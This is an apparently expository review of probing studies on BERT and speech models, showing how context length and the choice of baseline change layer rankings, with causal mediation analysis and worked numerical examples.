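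*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) also suggests that the number of reasoning steps matters. It gave language models short stories containing chains of relationships, and the models generally used more layers to combine information across tokens as the chains got longer. But a longer chain adds inferences as well as words, so this result doesn't show how many more layers the models would need for distance alone.

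Long and short examples of the same task also differ in their content. Vigneaux and colleagues measured the typical distance between the words in each grammatical relation in newspaper text. In 90% of cases, an auxiliary verb is at most two words from the verb it belongs to. For adverbial clauses, such as "because I forgot them" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", the corresponding figure is 17 words. A bin of long dependencies therefore contains many links between clauses and hardly any auxiliaries, so comparing it with a bin of short ones changes the kind of syntax being tested as well as the distance.

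Types of relation that span similar distances can also score differently. Clausal complements, such as "he needs cookies" in "I think he needs cookies", have the same 90% figure as adverbial clauses, 17 words. Yet BERT's scores on complements hardly fell with distance and were in the middle of the range overall, while adverbial clauses scored worst. Across 42 relations, Vigneaux and colleagues explained 74% of the variation in scores using the average distance, its spread, and the variety of words that the relation attaches to. Greater variety was associated with lower scores even after they controlled for distance.

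The bins hold length equal between the two tasks, but the dependencies in the 9+ bin are different relations from those in the 0–2 bin. This complicates the comparison between dependencies and entities, because some of the apparent effect of length may be an effect of grammatical type. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare short and long examples of the same relation, or lengthen a sentence without changing the relation.

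### Timescale in speech models

Researchers studying speech have run into a similar problem. A speech sound lasts a fraction of a second, a word longer, and a sentence several seconds, but the longer units also involve more abstract properties. If a model processes sounds in its lower layers and grammar in its higher ones, either length or abstraction could explain the difference.

de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, trained six models on 831 hours of spoken Dutch, without transcripts. They tested each layer for nine kinds of structure, from acoustic features through speech sounds, syllables and word forms to word meaning, part of speech and syntactic dependencies. Because the tests used different scores, the team compared the layers at which each score peaked.

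In two of the three types of model, acoustic, phonetic and syllabic structure peaked one after another in the earlier layers, and the form, meaning and grammar of words then peaked mostly together, in layer 7 of 12. A word's sound pattern and meaning share a timescale because both are properties of the whole word. If abstraction determined the layer, meaning should peak later than the sound pattern. De Heer Kloots and colleagues concluded that the hierarchy was "perhaps mostly dominated by timescale".

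This fits the argument about context length in BERT, but it is weaker evidence. The speech team compared structures that naturally have different timescales, without holding timescale fixed the way the bins hold context length fixed. They also note that timescale and abstraction often go together. For example, syntax emerged last in training, which could be because it is abstract or simply because it requires context from beyond a single word.

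There may be a general reason why abstraction and context length are hard to separate. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) describes language as having levels of hidden variables, where abstract variables, such as the topic, stay relevant for longer than the local constructions below them. In its illustration, a first-level variable lasts for two positions in the text and a second-level variable for four. If each layer of a network can compute only one further level, the variables that appear in later layers will be both more abstract and longer-lasting. Matching examples by length would then also remove some of the difference in abstraction.

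The third type of speech model, HuBERT-I2, did not follow this pattern. It had the same basic architecture and training recordings as the second type, HuBERT-I1, but it learned to predict categories derived from HuBERT-I1's sixth layer instead of from the raw sound. Meaning and syntax peaked in earlier layers than speech sounds, syllables and word forms. The recordings and their timescales had not changed, so the order in which these features peak must also depend on what a model learns to predict.

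## Comparing tasks at equal context length: mediation analysis

The reversals came from deliberately giving two tasks different lengths. In the second half of their paper, Slobodkin and colleagues instead give both tasks the same lengths and estimate how far apart the expected layers then are. They use causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not.

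### Two paths from task to layer

In their causal diagram, the task affects the expected layer both directly and through context length, which is the mediator. The direct effect includes every other way the task influences that layer. The gap between two tasks in the 2019 ranking is a total effect, which combines the direct effect with the one through context length. The claim that coreference comes late because of the linguistic knowledge it requires is about the direct effect alone.

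The distinction they use comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001), which illustrates it with a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. Comparing treated and untreated patients gives the drug's total effect, including any effect of the aspirin. To isolate the drug's direct effect, the researcher has to keep aspirin use from varying with treatment. Fixing one aspirin dose for everyone gives the controlled direct effect, while holding each patient to the dose they would have taken without the drug gives the natural direct effect.

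The natural and controlled direct effects can differ. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because this patient takes no aspirin when untreated and the drug does nothing without it. The controlled direct effect at an ordinary dose of aspirin is positive.

### The natural direct effect

Let E(t, b) be the expected layer of task t on the examples in length bin b, and p(b | t) the share of task t's examples in that bin. The natural direct effect of moving from task A to task B is

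NDE(A → B) = Σ p(b | A) · [E(B, b) − E(A, b)]

The bracket is the gap between the two tasks within one bin, where their lengths are roughly equal. The factor in front of it is the bin's weight, which comes from task A for both tasks, and the sum runs over the bins. Pearl derives this formula for the case where nothing else influences both the treatment and the mediator, and describes it as a "weighted average of the controlled direct effect".

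The table compares two invented tasks, A and B. Short examples make up 80% of A and 40% of B. The first two columns give the expected layer in each length bin, and the other two give the average expected layer under each task's mix of lengths.

| | Short | Long | Average with A's lengths | Average with B's lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Task B | 3 | 7 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
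| Gap | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

When each task keeps its own lengths, the gap is 5.4 − 2.4 = 3 layers. If both tasks have A's lengths, the gap is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 layers, which is the natural direct effect from A to B. B's longer examples account for the other 1.6 layers. If both tasks have B's lengths, the direct effect is 2.2 layers and length accounts for only 0.8. Both splits are valid. They differ because length matters more for task B, so the share of the gap due to length depends on which task's lengths serve as the reference.

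The arithmetic is the same as in the Covid-19 comparison. Applying China's age-specific death rates to Italy's mix of ages produced an overall rate of 5.5%, compared with Italy's 4.4%. The difference of 1.1 percentage points is a natural direct effect with Italy as the reference.

Ranking more than two tasks requires the same mix of lengths for all of them, so that each task has a single expected layer. Otherwise, the pairwise comparisons can contradict each other, and no ranking will fit them all. Suppose the expected layers on short and long examples are 2 and 6 for task A, 3 and 3 for task B, and 1 and 4 for task C. If A's data are all short, A comes before B on A's lengths (2 versus 3). If B's data are all long, B comes before C on B's lengths (3 versus 4). If C's data are half short and half long, C comes before A on C's lengths (2.5 versus 4).

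### The controlled effect

The controlled effect compares the tasks separately in each bin. In the table it is 1 layer for short examples and 3 for long ones. It requires no reference task, and it shows whether the order of the tasks depends on length. Suppose B is one layer higher than A on short examples and one layer lower on long ones. The natural direct effect is then 0.6 with A's lengths and −0.2 with B's, and neither figure shows that the order reverses as the examples get longer.

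Slobodkin and colleagues end their paper with best practices for future comparisons. The right measure depends on the purpose of the comparison. The natural direct effect suits comparisons of two tasks on realistic data, because it keeps one task's actual context lengths and gives a single answer. The controlled direct effect is better for testing whether the order of the tasks holds at every length, or for predicting the result on a dataset with a different mix of context lengths. It needs enough examples of both tasks in every reported length bin.

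### How much the gaps changed

In BERT-base, controlling for context length reversed the order of some pairs of tasks. It could also widen the gap between two tasks more than 50-fold, a change of 1.24 layers, or shrink it by 86%, a change of 0.73 layers.

The 50-fold figure makes the change look larger than it is, mainly because the gap started close to zero. A gap that grows by 1.24 layers and ends up more than 50 times as large must have started at about 0.025 layers or less, which is too small to justify ordering the tasks. The difference at matched lengths is still considerable, since two tasks that had looked tied were about 1.3 layers apart in a 12-layer model.

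The other figure is a bigger problem for the 2019 method. A gap that shrinks by 0.73 layers, or 86%, must have gone from about 0.85 layers to about 0.12. Most of what looked like a clear difference between two tasks therefore came from the lengths of their examples. Since length can create an apparent order as well as hide a real one, a large gap in an uncontrolled ranking isn't necessarily more reliable than a small one.

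### Counting 196 rankings

The figure of 196 comes from a separate calculation. Depending on the mix of lengths, a task's expected layer can lie anywhere between the lowest and highest values of its bins. An ordering of the seven tasks is possible if we can get that order by picking one value from each task's range.

In an invented example, task A has a range of 2–4, task B 3–5 and task C 4.5–6. A always comes before C because its range ends before C's begins. B's range overlaps with both, so B can come first (B at 3, A at 3.5), in the middle, or last (C at 4.6, B at 4.9). The ranges therefore allow three of the six orderings.

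Varying the context lengths can produce only 196 of the 7! = 5,040 conceivable orderings of the seven tasks, or just under 4%. So BERT limits the order a good deal even when researchers can choose any lengths. At most five of the seven tasks can be completely interchangeable, because if any six of the ranges had a value in common, those six tasks alone could appear in 720 different orders, more than the 196 possible.

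The count also includes mixes of lengths that nobody would collect, because it sets each task's mix independently. One task can consist entirely of its shortest examples while another consists entirely of its longest. Dependencies, for instance, have a lower expected layer than named entities in every length range, so they stay lower whenever both tasks have the same mix and each range is weighted by its share of examples. Entities come before dependencies only when the two tasks have different mixes of lengths.

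Sampling error probably inflates the number of possible rankings too. Each task's range runs from its lowest bin value to its highest, and small bins are more likely to give extreme values by chance. This widens the ranges, so they overlap more and permit more orders. The 196 rankings are good evidence that the order depends on the dataset, but we can't infer much from them about how uncertain the order is on an ordinary dataset, because an ordering that requires seven bizarre test sets counts as much as one that requires slight changes to the existing ones.

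### Equal lengths with unequal gains

Discarding test examples until every task has the same mix of lengths, then rerunning the original code, is a simpler correction, but it can still give the wrong order. In the table below, half of each task's examples are short and half are long, and "gain" is the increase in accuracy from layer 0 to the full model.

| | Short: expected layer | Short: gain | Long: expected layer | Long: gain | Recomputed expected layer | Average by share |
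|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 2 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.20 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Task B | 3 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.05 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

A is one layer lower than B at each length. But the original formula also weights lengths by gain, so A's overall value is (0.05 × 2 + 0.20 × 5) / 0.25 = 4.4, while B's is (0.20 × 3 + 0.05 × 6) / 0.25 = 3.6. A appears 0.8 layers higher than B, even though the test sets match perfectly.

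Matching the test sets does not match the mix of long and short examples behind each task's expected layer. The expected layer averages only over the examples that become solvable with context, and 80% of these are long for A, against 20% for B. The reversal is therefore consistent with the theorem Pearl (2013) cites in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, which rules out a reversal when an action leaves the relative sizes of the subgroups unchanged.

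The published natural direct effect weights the bins only by their share, so the averages are 3.5 for A and 4.5 for B, and the one-layer gap is in the right direction.

Averaging by share, however, gives a bin its full share of the weight even if context hardly helps there, and the expected layer of such a bin may mean very little. If scores in a bin rise by 2 points at layer 3, fall by 1 point at layer 10 and are otherwise flat, the total gain is 1 point and the expected layer is (3 × 2 − 10 × 1) / 1 = −4, a layer that does not exist. The original formula would give this bin little influence. Anyone who averages by share should also report the total gain in each bin, so that readers can see which expected layers were calculated from a total gain close to zero.

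### Why the long examples are long

The natural direct effect has a causal interpretation only under certain assumptions. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists several, including that no unmeasured variable influences both treatment and outcome, both treatment and mediator, or both mediator and outcome. It calls these assumptions very strong, but says they hold in experiments that randomise both the treatment and the mediator. Slobodkin and colleagues choose the task, but they select existing examples by length rather than randomising length, so whatever made those examples long may also affect the outcome.

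*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) shows that when the mediator and the outcome share an unmeasured cause, comparing groups at the same value of the mediator creates a misleading association. In the birth-weight paradox, one of the paper's examples, babies of smokers had a higher risk of dying than babies of non-smokers, but a lower risk among babies with low birth weight. A non-smoker's baby must be small for some other reason, such as malnutrition, which may be more dangerous than smoking, so the reversal probably doesn't mean that smoking protects small babies.

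Something similar could happen in a bin of long examples. In a simple sentence, a pronoun can easily be ten words from the name it refers to, whereas many dependencies of that length link one clause to another. If nested clauses also raise the expected layer, the long dependencies are unusually hard for dependencies, while the long coreference pairs are fairly typical. Matching by length would then make dependencies look later, relative to coreference, than length alone would justify.

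Nesting could realistically play this role. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) tested probes that reconstruct dependency trees and found that they did worse when related words were further apart and when the relation was more deeply nested in the tree. The predictability of the words made no difference. Since these three properties may be related, the study also trained a classifier on all of them to predict whether the probe would detect a given dependency, and distance and depth were again the best predictors. These results concern accuracy, so they don't establish that depth shifts the expected layer, but a comparison that matches on distance and ignores depth omits a plausible common cause.

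The bins are also too coarse to equalise length completely. The last bin, 9+ tokens, has no upper limit. If coreference pairs in that bin typically span 20 tokens and names span 11, the two are still compared as if they were equal in length.

Context length can still influence the measured layer through the probe's training data, because Slobodkin and colleagues matched only the test examples. The formula evaluates coreference at the length distribution of named entities, but with a probe trained on coreference's own length distribution. Removing that influence would require training the probes on matched data too.

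### Bins that one task hardly fills

The formula also needs examples of both tasks at every context length where the reference task has any. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) states this as a requirement that one group's range of mediator values cover the other's, and recommends checking it against the data. In probing, this is easy when the named entity task is the reference, because coreference data contain plenty of close pairs. Using coreference as the reference would require many names of ten or more tokens, and few exist. When two tasks have very different lengths, the one with the narrower range is therefore the safer reference.

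Small datasets make this worse. Tenney, Xia and colleagues list about 1,100 test examples for the proto-role dataset SPR1 and 2,700 for relation classification, so a bin with 1% of the examples would hold about 11 and 27 of them, respectively. They put the 95% confidence interval for the whole SPR1 test set at about ±1 point. Sampling error is proportional to the inverse square root of the sample size, so the interval for the SPR1 bin would be about ±10 points, wider than the 6.9 points that BERT-base gained on this task. The gains between layers should be less noisy than the scores, because every layer's probe is tested on the same examples, but an expected layer calculated from 11 examples would still be unreliable.

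Slobodkin and colleagues left out part-of-speech tagging, so the mediation analysis does not test the first step of the pipeline. Tagging comes first in the ranking by Tenney, Das and Pavlick, but its single-word examples are also the shortest, so an effect of length alone would put it first too. Comparing tagging with only the 0–2 bin of the other tasks would be a partial test. If short dependencies and short coreference pairs still came later, the small remaining difference in length would be unlikely to explain the order.

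The analysis also covers only BERT-base. In another model, length could have a stronger or weaker influence, and matching it could change different pairs.

### Whether distance is part of the task

Even if all these technical problems were solved, it would still be unclear whether context length is a separate variable that the task affects, as the diagram assumes, or part of the task itself.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise an objection of this kind to causal studies of discrimination. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the most competitive ones. The usual causal diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and another path through choice of department. Calculating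 a direct effect assumes modularity, which means that each arrow can change while the others stay the same. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what makes it a social status, so imagining them away changes the category itself rather than isolating it from its effects.

The same argument applies to coreference. When two mentions of a person are within two tokens of each other, the examples are mostly like "Maria hurt herself", where grammar nearly settles the answer. Deciding whether "she" refers to a person mentioned 15 words earlier involves keeping track of several people and judging which of them the sentence is still about. If tracking across a stretch of text is what makes coreference a distinct task, restricting it to close pairs substitutes a different task instead of removing a confounder.

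One weakness of the argument is that an example doesn't need any particular distance to belong to either task. "Maria hurt herself" is coreference over a short distance, and some dependencies span a dozen words. This is why Slobodkin and colleagues could compare the two tasks at equal lengths, and it makes context length different from the features that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have in mind. The typical spread of distances may be essential to coreference, but that is a property of the whole collection, which makes it a weaker reason for refusing to compare individual examples.

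Fixing the length therefore changes the question, but often to the one that the pipeline claim raises. If BERT works out coreference from a parse, as the old software did, it should need the syntax before it can resolve even close pairs. If BERT resolves close pairs as early as it labels dependencies of the same length, the late position of coreference in the overall ranking is no evidence of a pipeline, even if long distances are typical of coreference. The overall figure is more relevant to a reader who only wants to know which layers are useful for coreference in news text, because news text contains the distant pairs.

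Comparing tasks at equal context length would still not isolate linguistic knowledge, because the direct effect includes the effects of every other difference between the tasks. For example, a coreference probe has 2 possible labels, while a semantic-role probe has 66. Some tasks mark one span and others mark two. Of the 21 pairs among the seven tasks, only the six within OntoNotes use the same collection of texts. The other pairs also differ in their texts, such as web text and news.

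### When to leave length alone

The best defence of the 2019 ranking comes from the same causal theory as the criticism. In his paper on Simpson's paradox, Pearl gives an example in which 50% of patients recover with a drug and 40% without it. But in one subgroup the rates are 60% with the drug and 70% without, and in the other they are 20% and 30%. If the subgroups are men and women, the drug does harm. It seems to help overall only because men recover more often anyway and were more likely to take it.

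Now suppose the same figures describe patients with low and high blood pressure after treatment, and the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure. Although the figures are the same, the overall rate is now the right guide, because moving patients into the healthier group is part of what the drug does.

Under Pearl's back-door criterion for estimating a total effect, the variable that the analyst holds fixed must not be a consequence of the treatment, and it must block every non-causal path between treatment and outcome. Gender meets both conditions in the drug example. Blood pressure after treatment fails the first, and so does context length in the diagram of Slobodkin and colleagues, where the task affects it. Cinelli and colleagues call holding such a variable fixed "overcontrol bias", but add that it is appropriate for estimating a controlled direct effect. If the critics' diagram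 is right, the uncontrolled ranking is the correct way to estimate the total effect of the task.

That total effect is useful to know. In Pearl's example of a drug that causes headaches, the total effect is the drug's benefit to the population under existing patterns of aspirin use. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know how many of BERT's layers have to run before a probe can resolve references in ordinary text should test the probe on the distances that occur in ordinary text.

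The defence depends on the data being natural, but the probing datasets are only partly natural. Edge probing takes one sentence at a time, so the coreference data leave out every pair that crosses a sentence boundary, including many of the most distant pairs. Tenney, Xia and colleagues also generated the non-matching pairs themselves. A ranking based on real documents might put coreference even higher, or might differ in ways that are hard to guess.

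Even with perfectly natural data, a total effect would not carry over well to other datasets. Pearl's example is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, so the pill prevents some by preventing pregnancies. Its total effect therefore depends on how likely pregnancy is in a given population, while its direct effect on the blood stays the same. Similarly, the uncontrolled ranking of tasks depends on the sentences in the dataset, so a corpus with longer sentences could reorder the tasks without any change to BERT.

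## Usual and unusual word tags: when the measure changes the order

Examples in part-of-speech tagging hardly vary in length, but they differ in how much context a probe needs to label them. "Run" is a verb in "they run every morning" and a noun in "she went for a run". If "run" is usually a verb in the training data, a probe can label it correctly in the first sentence from the word alone. It will probably get the second wrong unless the vector also contains information about the neighbouring words.

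In *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) split a tagging dataset into words with their most frequent tag, or usual tag, and words with any other tag, or unusual tag. Both groups have the same labels, probe and source texts, so they are easier to compare than tagging and coreference. They expected BERT to need deeper layers for unusual tags, because these depend more on context. One common measure gives this order, but another gives the reverse.

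### What a layer adds to the word itself

The expectation came from earlier work on a weakness of ordinary baselines. Researchers often score a layer by taking the score of a probe trained on it and subtracting the score of a probe trained only on the word vectors of layer 0. Suppose the word alone determines 90 of 100 tags, and a higher layer encodes only the other ten. A probe on that layer would score far lower than one on layer 0, so the difference would be negative, even though the layer encodes the tags that the word vectors don't.

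In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed giving the probe both sets of vectors at once:

conditional score = Score(layer 0 joined to layer l) − Score(layer 0 joined to zeros)

The zeros keep the probe's input the same size. In the example, the probe could get 100 tags right with the joined vectors, so the layer would score +10.

They measured the probe's remaining uncertainty in bits, as the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct tag. A probe that always gives the correct tag a probability of one half has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a perfect probe has 0. The reduction in this number is the information that a particular type of probe, here a linear one, can use. Shannon's mutual information would not work for this because it doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. For example, a code number unique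 to each sentence has as much mutual information with the tags as BERT's vectors for that sentence.

The main experiment used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT with 12 layers above the word vectors. The table gives the remaining uncertainty about part of speech, so lower values are better.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer alone | 0.336 | 0.145 | 0.117 | 0.129 | 0.161 |
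| Joined to layer 0 | 0.335 | 0.141 | 0.109 | 0.108 | 0.116 |

The last layer is 0.044 bits worse than the best one when probed alone, but only 0.008 bits worse when probed together with layer 0. The upper layers therefore lose mostly information that the word vectors could have supplied. In ELMo, conditioning on layer 0 reduced the first contextual layer's lead over the second from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. The differences between layers shrank a little for dependency labels in RoBERTa, and the pattern stayed the same for named entities and sentiment.

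Hewitt and colleagues concluded that part-of-speech information remains accessible in deeper layers than researchers had thought. The best layer moves from 4 to 8, but that shift means little by itself because the joined scores for layers 3 to 11 are all within 0.003 bits of each other. Their evidence that the information persists is much stronger than their evidence that any particular layer encodes it best.

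### Four measures and a share

Kunz and Kuhlmann took up this method and added a second choice. A researcher can compare each layer either with layer 0, which they call a global baseline, or with the layer immediately below it, a local baseline. Together with the choice of whether to condition on the baseline, this gives four measures. Acc(l) is the accuracy of a probe on layer l, and Acc(l, k) is the accuracy of a probe on layers l and k joined.

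| | Global baseline | Local baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Without conditioning | Acc(l) − Acc(0) | Acc(l) − Acc(l − 1) |
| With conditioning | Acc(l, 0) − Acc(0) | Acc(l, l − 1) − Acc(l − 1) |

The first global measure is ordinary accuracy minus a constant, so it peaks wherever accuracy peaks. The local measures resemble the differential score of Tenney, Das and Pavlick, except that their probes also used all the lower layers. Conditioning matters for the local measures when a layer loses some information while gaining other information. If the probe solves ten new examples at layer 5 but fails on ten it solved before, the gain is zero without conditioning and may be as high as ten with it.

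To compare tasks with different total gains, Kunz and Kuhlmann also calculate each layer's share of the emergent information. Writing G(l) for the local gain with conditioning, the share is

EMI(l) = max(0, G(l)) / Σ max(0, G(k))

with the sum running over all layers above 0. Negative gains count as zero, and the shares add up to 1.

A hypothetical accuracy curve for unusual tags in a model with five layers above the word vectors shows how much the global and local answers can differ.

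| Layer | Accuracy | Gain over layer 0 | Gain over the layer below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | – | – |
| 1 | 75 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 81 | 21 | 6 |
| 3 | 84 | 24 | 3 |
| 4 | 86 | 26 | 2 |
| 5 | 85 | 25 | −1 |

The global measure puts these tags at layer 4, and the local measure at layer 1. Accuracy is highest at layer 4, but that layer adds only 2 of the 26 points gained up to that layer.

Now suppose accuracy on usual tags is 96, 97, 99, 98.5, 98 and 97.5 over the same layers. Both measures place usual tags at layer 2. The global measure therefore places unusual tags two layers after usual ones, while the local measure places them one layer before.

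Real curves have this shape too. In the RoBERTa experiment, tagging accuracy rose from 90.8% at layer 0 to 96.8% at layer 1 and peaked at 97.6% at layer 4, so 6.0 of the 6.8 points gained came between layers 0 and 1.

### Tags in seven BERT models

Kunz and Kuhlmann applied the measures to seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on a different language. They trained probes on 1,000 sentences per language and averaged accuracy over ten random starts. Each cell below gives the layer with the highest value for usual tags, then for unusual tags.

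| Model | Global | Global, conditional | Local | Local, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 4 / 6 | 4 / 6 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| German | 6 / 11 | 8 / 10 | 4 / 1 | 4 / 1 |
| English | 4 / 7 | 10 / 8 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Finnish | 3 / 4 | 7 / 5 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Hebrew | 3 / 5 | 8 / 7 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| Swedish | 3 / 5 | 11 / 6 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| Turkish | 2 / 5 | 3 / 11 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |

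Accuracy peaks later for unusual tags in every model, as Kunz and Kuhlmann had expected. The average peak is at layer 6.1 for unusual tags and 3.6 for usual ones. By local gain, however, unusual tags come earlier than usual ones in five of the models, or four with conditioning, and tie in the rest. Unusual tags average layer 1.3 with or without conditioning, while usual tags average 2.3 without it and 2.1 with it.

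The global conditional measure hardly separates the two groups. Unusual tags have a slightly higher average peak layer (7.6 against 7.3), but only because of the Turkish model. Without it, the averages would be 7.0 for unusual tags and 8.0 for usual ones. The peaks may also be close to arbitrary. When Hewitt and colleagues joined each of RoBERTa's layers to layer 0, tagging accuracy was 97.7% at every layer from 4 to 11, so a tiny fluctuation could have put the peak at any of them.

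Unusual tags don't seem to explain why conditioning makes part of speech appear deeper. Conditioning generally moved the peak to a deeper layer in these models, as it had in RoBERTa. If the persistent information mainly concerned unusual tags, scores on those tags should fall least in the upper layers. But the full curves show that they fell more steeply than scores on usual tags in five of the seven models. Only the Czech and Turkish models showed the opposite.

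### Why the first layer does so much

The shares of emergent information, averaged over the seven models, are more informative than the single largest gain. They include the two syntactic tasks discussed below.

| Layers | Usual tags | Unusual tags | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% | 35.4% | 19.8% | 15.7% |
| 1–2 | 54.0% | 61.8% | 47.3% | 40.3% |
| 1–3 | 75.7% | 76.5% | 67.1% | 61.5% |

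Layer 1 contributes about 12 percentage points more of the total for unusual tags than for usual ones. By layer 3 the difference has shrunk to less than one point, and usual tags are ahead in four of the seven models, so the reversal comes mostly from layer 1.

Layer 0 has no context, so layer 1 is the first layer that can use any. If context helps a task a lot and each further layer helps less than the one before, the largest gain will come at layer 1. Unusual tags benefit from context more than usual tags do, so they have more to gain there. But a tag can depend on context without needing many layers of processing. In "she went for a run", for example, the word "a" is enough to rule out a verb.

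The probe might even infer the part of speech itself. Kunz's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2024), describes an earlier experiment in which a probe predicted a word's neighbours from that word's BERT vector. It identified more than half of the direct neighbours exactly. A probe that can detect "a" before "run" could learn to answer "noun" even if BERT never computed a part of speech. Kunz and Kuhlmann likewise suspect that the features behind most of the gain are "surprisingly shallow".

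Another possible explanation is that the unusual group contains many words that never occur in the training sentences. The split goes back to *Test Harder than You Train* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2021), which tested probes on examples harder than those in their training data. An example was easy if its tag was the word's most frequent tag in the training sentences, and hard otherwise. A word missing from those sentences has no most frequent tag, so it counts as hard, and a sample of 1,000 sentences leaves out many words.

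If the 2022 split works the same way, its unusual group mixes words like "run" used as nouns with words that were not in the probe's training data. The accuracies suggest that it does. "Run" has essentially the same layer-0 vector whether it is a noun or a verb, so a probe that has learned the usual tags should get nearly all the truly unusual ones wrong at layer 0. Yet in the English model, accuracy on the unusual group was above 60% at that layer. Unfamiliar words would explain this, because a probe can often predict a new word's tag from the word's similarity to known ones.

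Some of the jump at layer 1 might then have little to do with the rest of the sentence. BERT splits many rare words into pieces, and in the 2021 experiments the probe received only the vector of the last piece. Layer 1 is the first layer where that vector can include information from the word's other pieces. To measure this effect, researchers would have to score unfamiliar words separately from familiar words with unusual tags.

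The layer profile also depends on the examples used to train the probe. In Kunz and Kuhlmann's 2021 study, probes trained on all examples scored 11 to 35 points lower on the hard group than on the full test set, depending on the layer. Probes trained only on usual tags scored 23 to 42 points lower, and their accuracy was very low in the first layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann inferred that probes on early layers rely heavily on word forms, and that later layers contain information that generalises better.

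### Parents and grandparents

The second pair of tasks concerns the dependency tree, in which every word except the root depends on another word, its parent. The parent's parent is the grandparent. In "Maria carried the boxes into the cellar", the treebanks that Kunz and Kuhlmann used would attach "into" to "cellar", and "cellar" to "carried". Given the vector for "into", the probe must predict in one task that the parent is two words to the right, and in the other that the grandparent is three words to the left. Kunz and Kuhlmann left out distances above 15.

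They expected grandparents to need deeper layers, since finding one takes two steps up the tree. Blevins and colleagues had found a similar order in recurrent networks.

Choosing the layer with the highest accuracy gave an average layer of 6.1 for parents and 6.7 for grandparents. Conditioning on layer 0 changed these averages to 6.7 and 7.0, which narrowed the gap. Choosing the layer with the largest local gain gave an average of 2.1 for both, and with conditioning grandparents came slightly earlier, at 2.0 compared with 2.1 for parents.

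The early shares fit the expected order better. On average, the first one, two and three layers all contribute more of the total for parents than for grandparents. This also holds in 15 of the 21 individual comparisons, one for each model and number of layers. This modest result doesn't isolate the effect of the extra step up the tree, because grandparents are often further away than parents and the experiment did not match the two tasks for context length.

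The models also disagreed widely. In English, the first three layers supplied 79% of the emergent information for parents and 57% for grandparents. In Hebrew, the order was reversed, at 27% and 51%. But the Hebrew probes improved on layer 0 by about two points at most on these tasks, while the English probes improved by more than 15. When the total gain is as small as it was in Hebrew, a fluctuation of a few tenths of a point can move a large share of it from one layer to another.

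The formula makes this worse by setting negative gains to zero. Suppose accuracy rises by 2 points at layer 1 and then fluctuates by 0.2 points, rising at five of the later layers. Those five rises add 1 point to the total gain, which reduces layer 1's share from 100% to 67%. If the gain at layer 1 were 20 points, the same fluctuations would reduce its share only to 95%. Usual tags are vulnerable to this problem because their accuracy starts close to the maximum. In German and Turkish, layer 1's share for usual tags is exactly zero.

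Kunz and Kuhlmann see the disagreement between models as a reason to doubt how far such results generalise. They do not attribute it to the languages, because the seven models also differ in their training data and some details of training. Averages over seven such models are a rough guide at best, and a study of English BERT alone could easily have produced a different ranking if it had used another model of the same size.

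### Where information is available and where it is added

The global and local measures suit different questions. Someone who wants to build a tagger on top of BERT needs the layer with the highest accuracy, where the most information is available. Someone who wants to know the order of BERT's processing steps needs to find where the information is added. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that the second question is closer to the idea of a pipeline. In the old software, the tagger's place was the point where it added the tags, no matter how long later programs kept using them.

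This is a good argument against inferring a pipeline from the layers where accuracy peaks. In Kunz's later summary, the middle layers do best because they preserve and accumulate what earlier layers have contributed. A late peak can therefore reflect a few final improvements, or just that the layer preserves earlier contributions well.

The largest local gain can also mislead about where a task is handled, because it leaves out the gains at other layers. An old tagger finished before the parser began, but in the invented curve, layer 1 adds 15 points and the next three layers add another 11. Those later gains may include the examples that need syntactic analysis, and calling layer 1 the place where the model handles unusual tags would overlook them. The cumulative shares are more informative because they show how the gains are spread across layers.

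Local measures also rely on information building up from one layer to the next. Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that transformers have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so information can skip a layer's computation. If a property is easy to read at layer 2, hard to read at layer 3 and easy again at layer 4, a local measure attributes to layer 4 information that was already readable at layer 2. Conditioning on layer 3 alone doesn't prevent this, but the cumulative probes of Tenney, Das and Pavlick do, because they also include layer 2.

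The shares also don't measure losses, which Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest tracking by applying the local measures in reverse order. In their data, conditioning on the layer below changed the shares by only 5.6 percentage points on average for tags and 3.9 for the syntactic tasks, while the differences between the paired tasks averaged 16.9 and 11.1 points. For these tasks, the choice between a global and a local baseline matters far more than whether to condition.

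### The mix of tags in a dataset

A tagging dataset contains both kinds of example, so its overall accuracy at each layer depends on their proportions, just as it depends on the mix of lengths in other tasks. The two invented curves from earlier give these results:

| Share of unusual tags | Layer with highest accuracy | Layer with largest local gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 2 |
| 30% | 4 | 1 |

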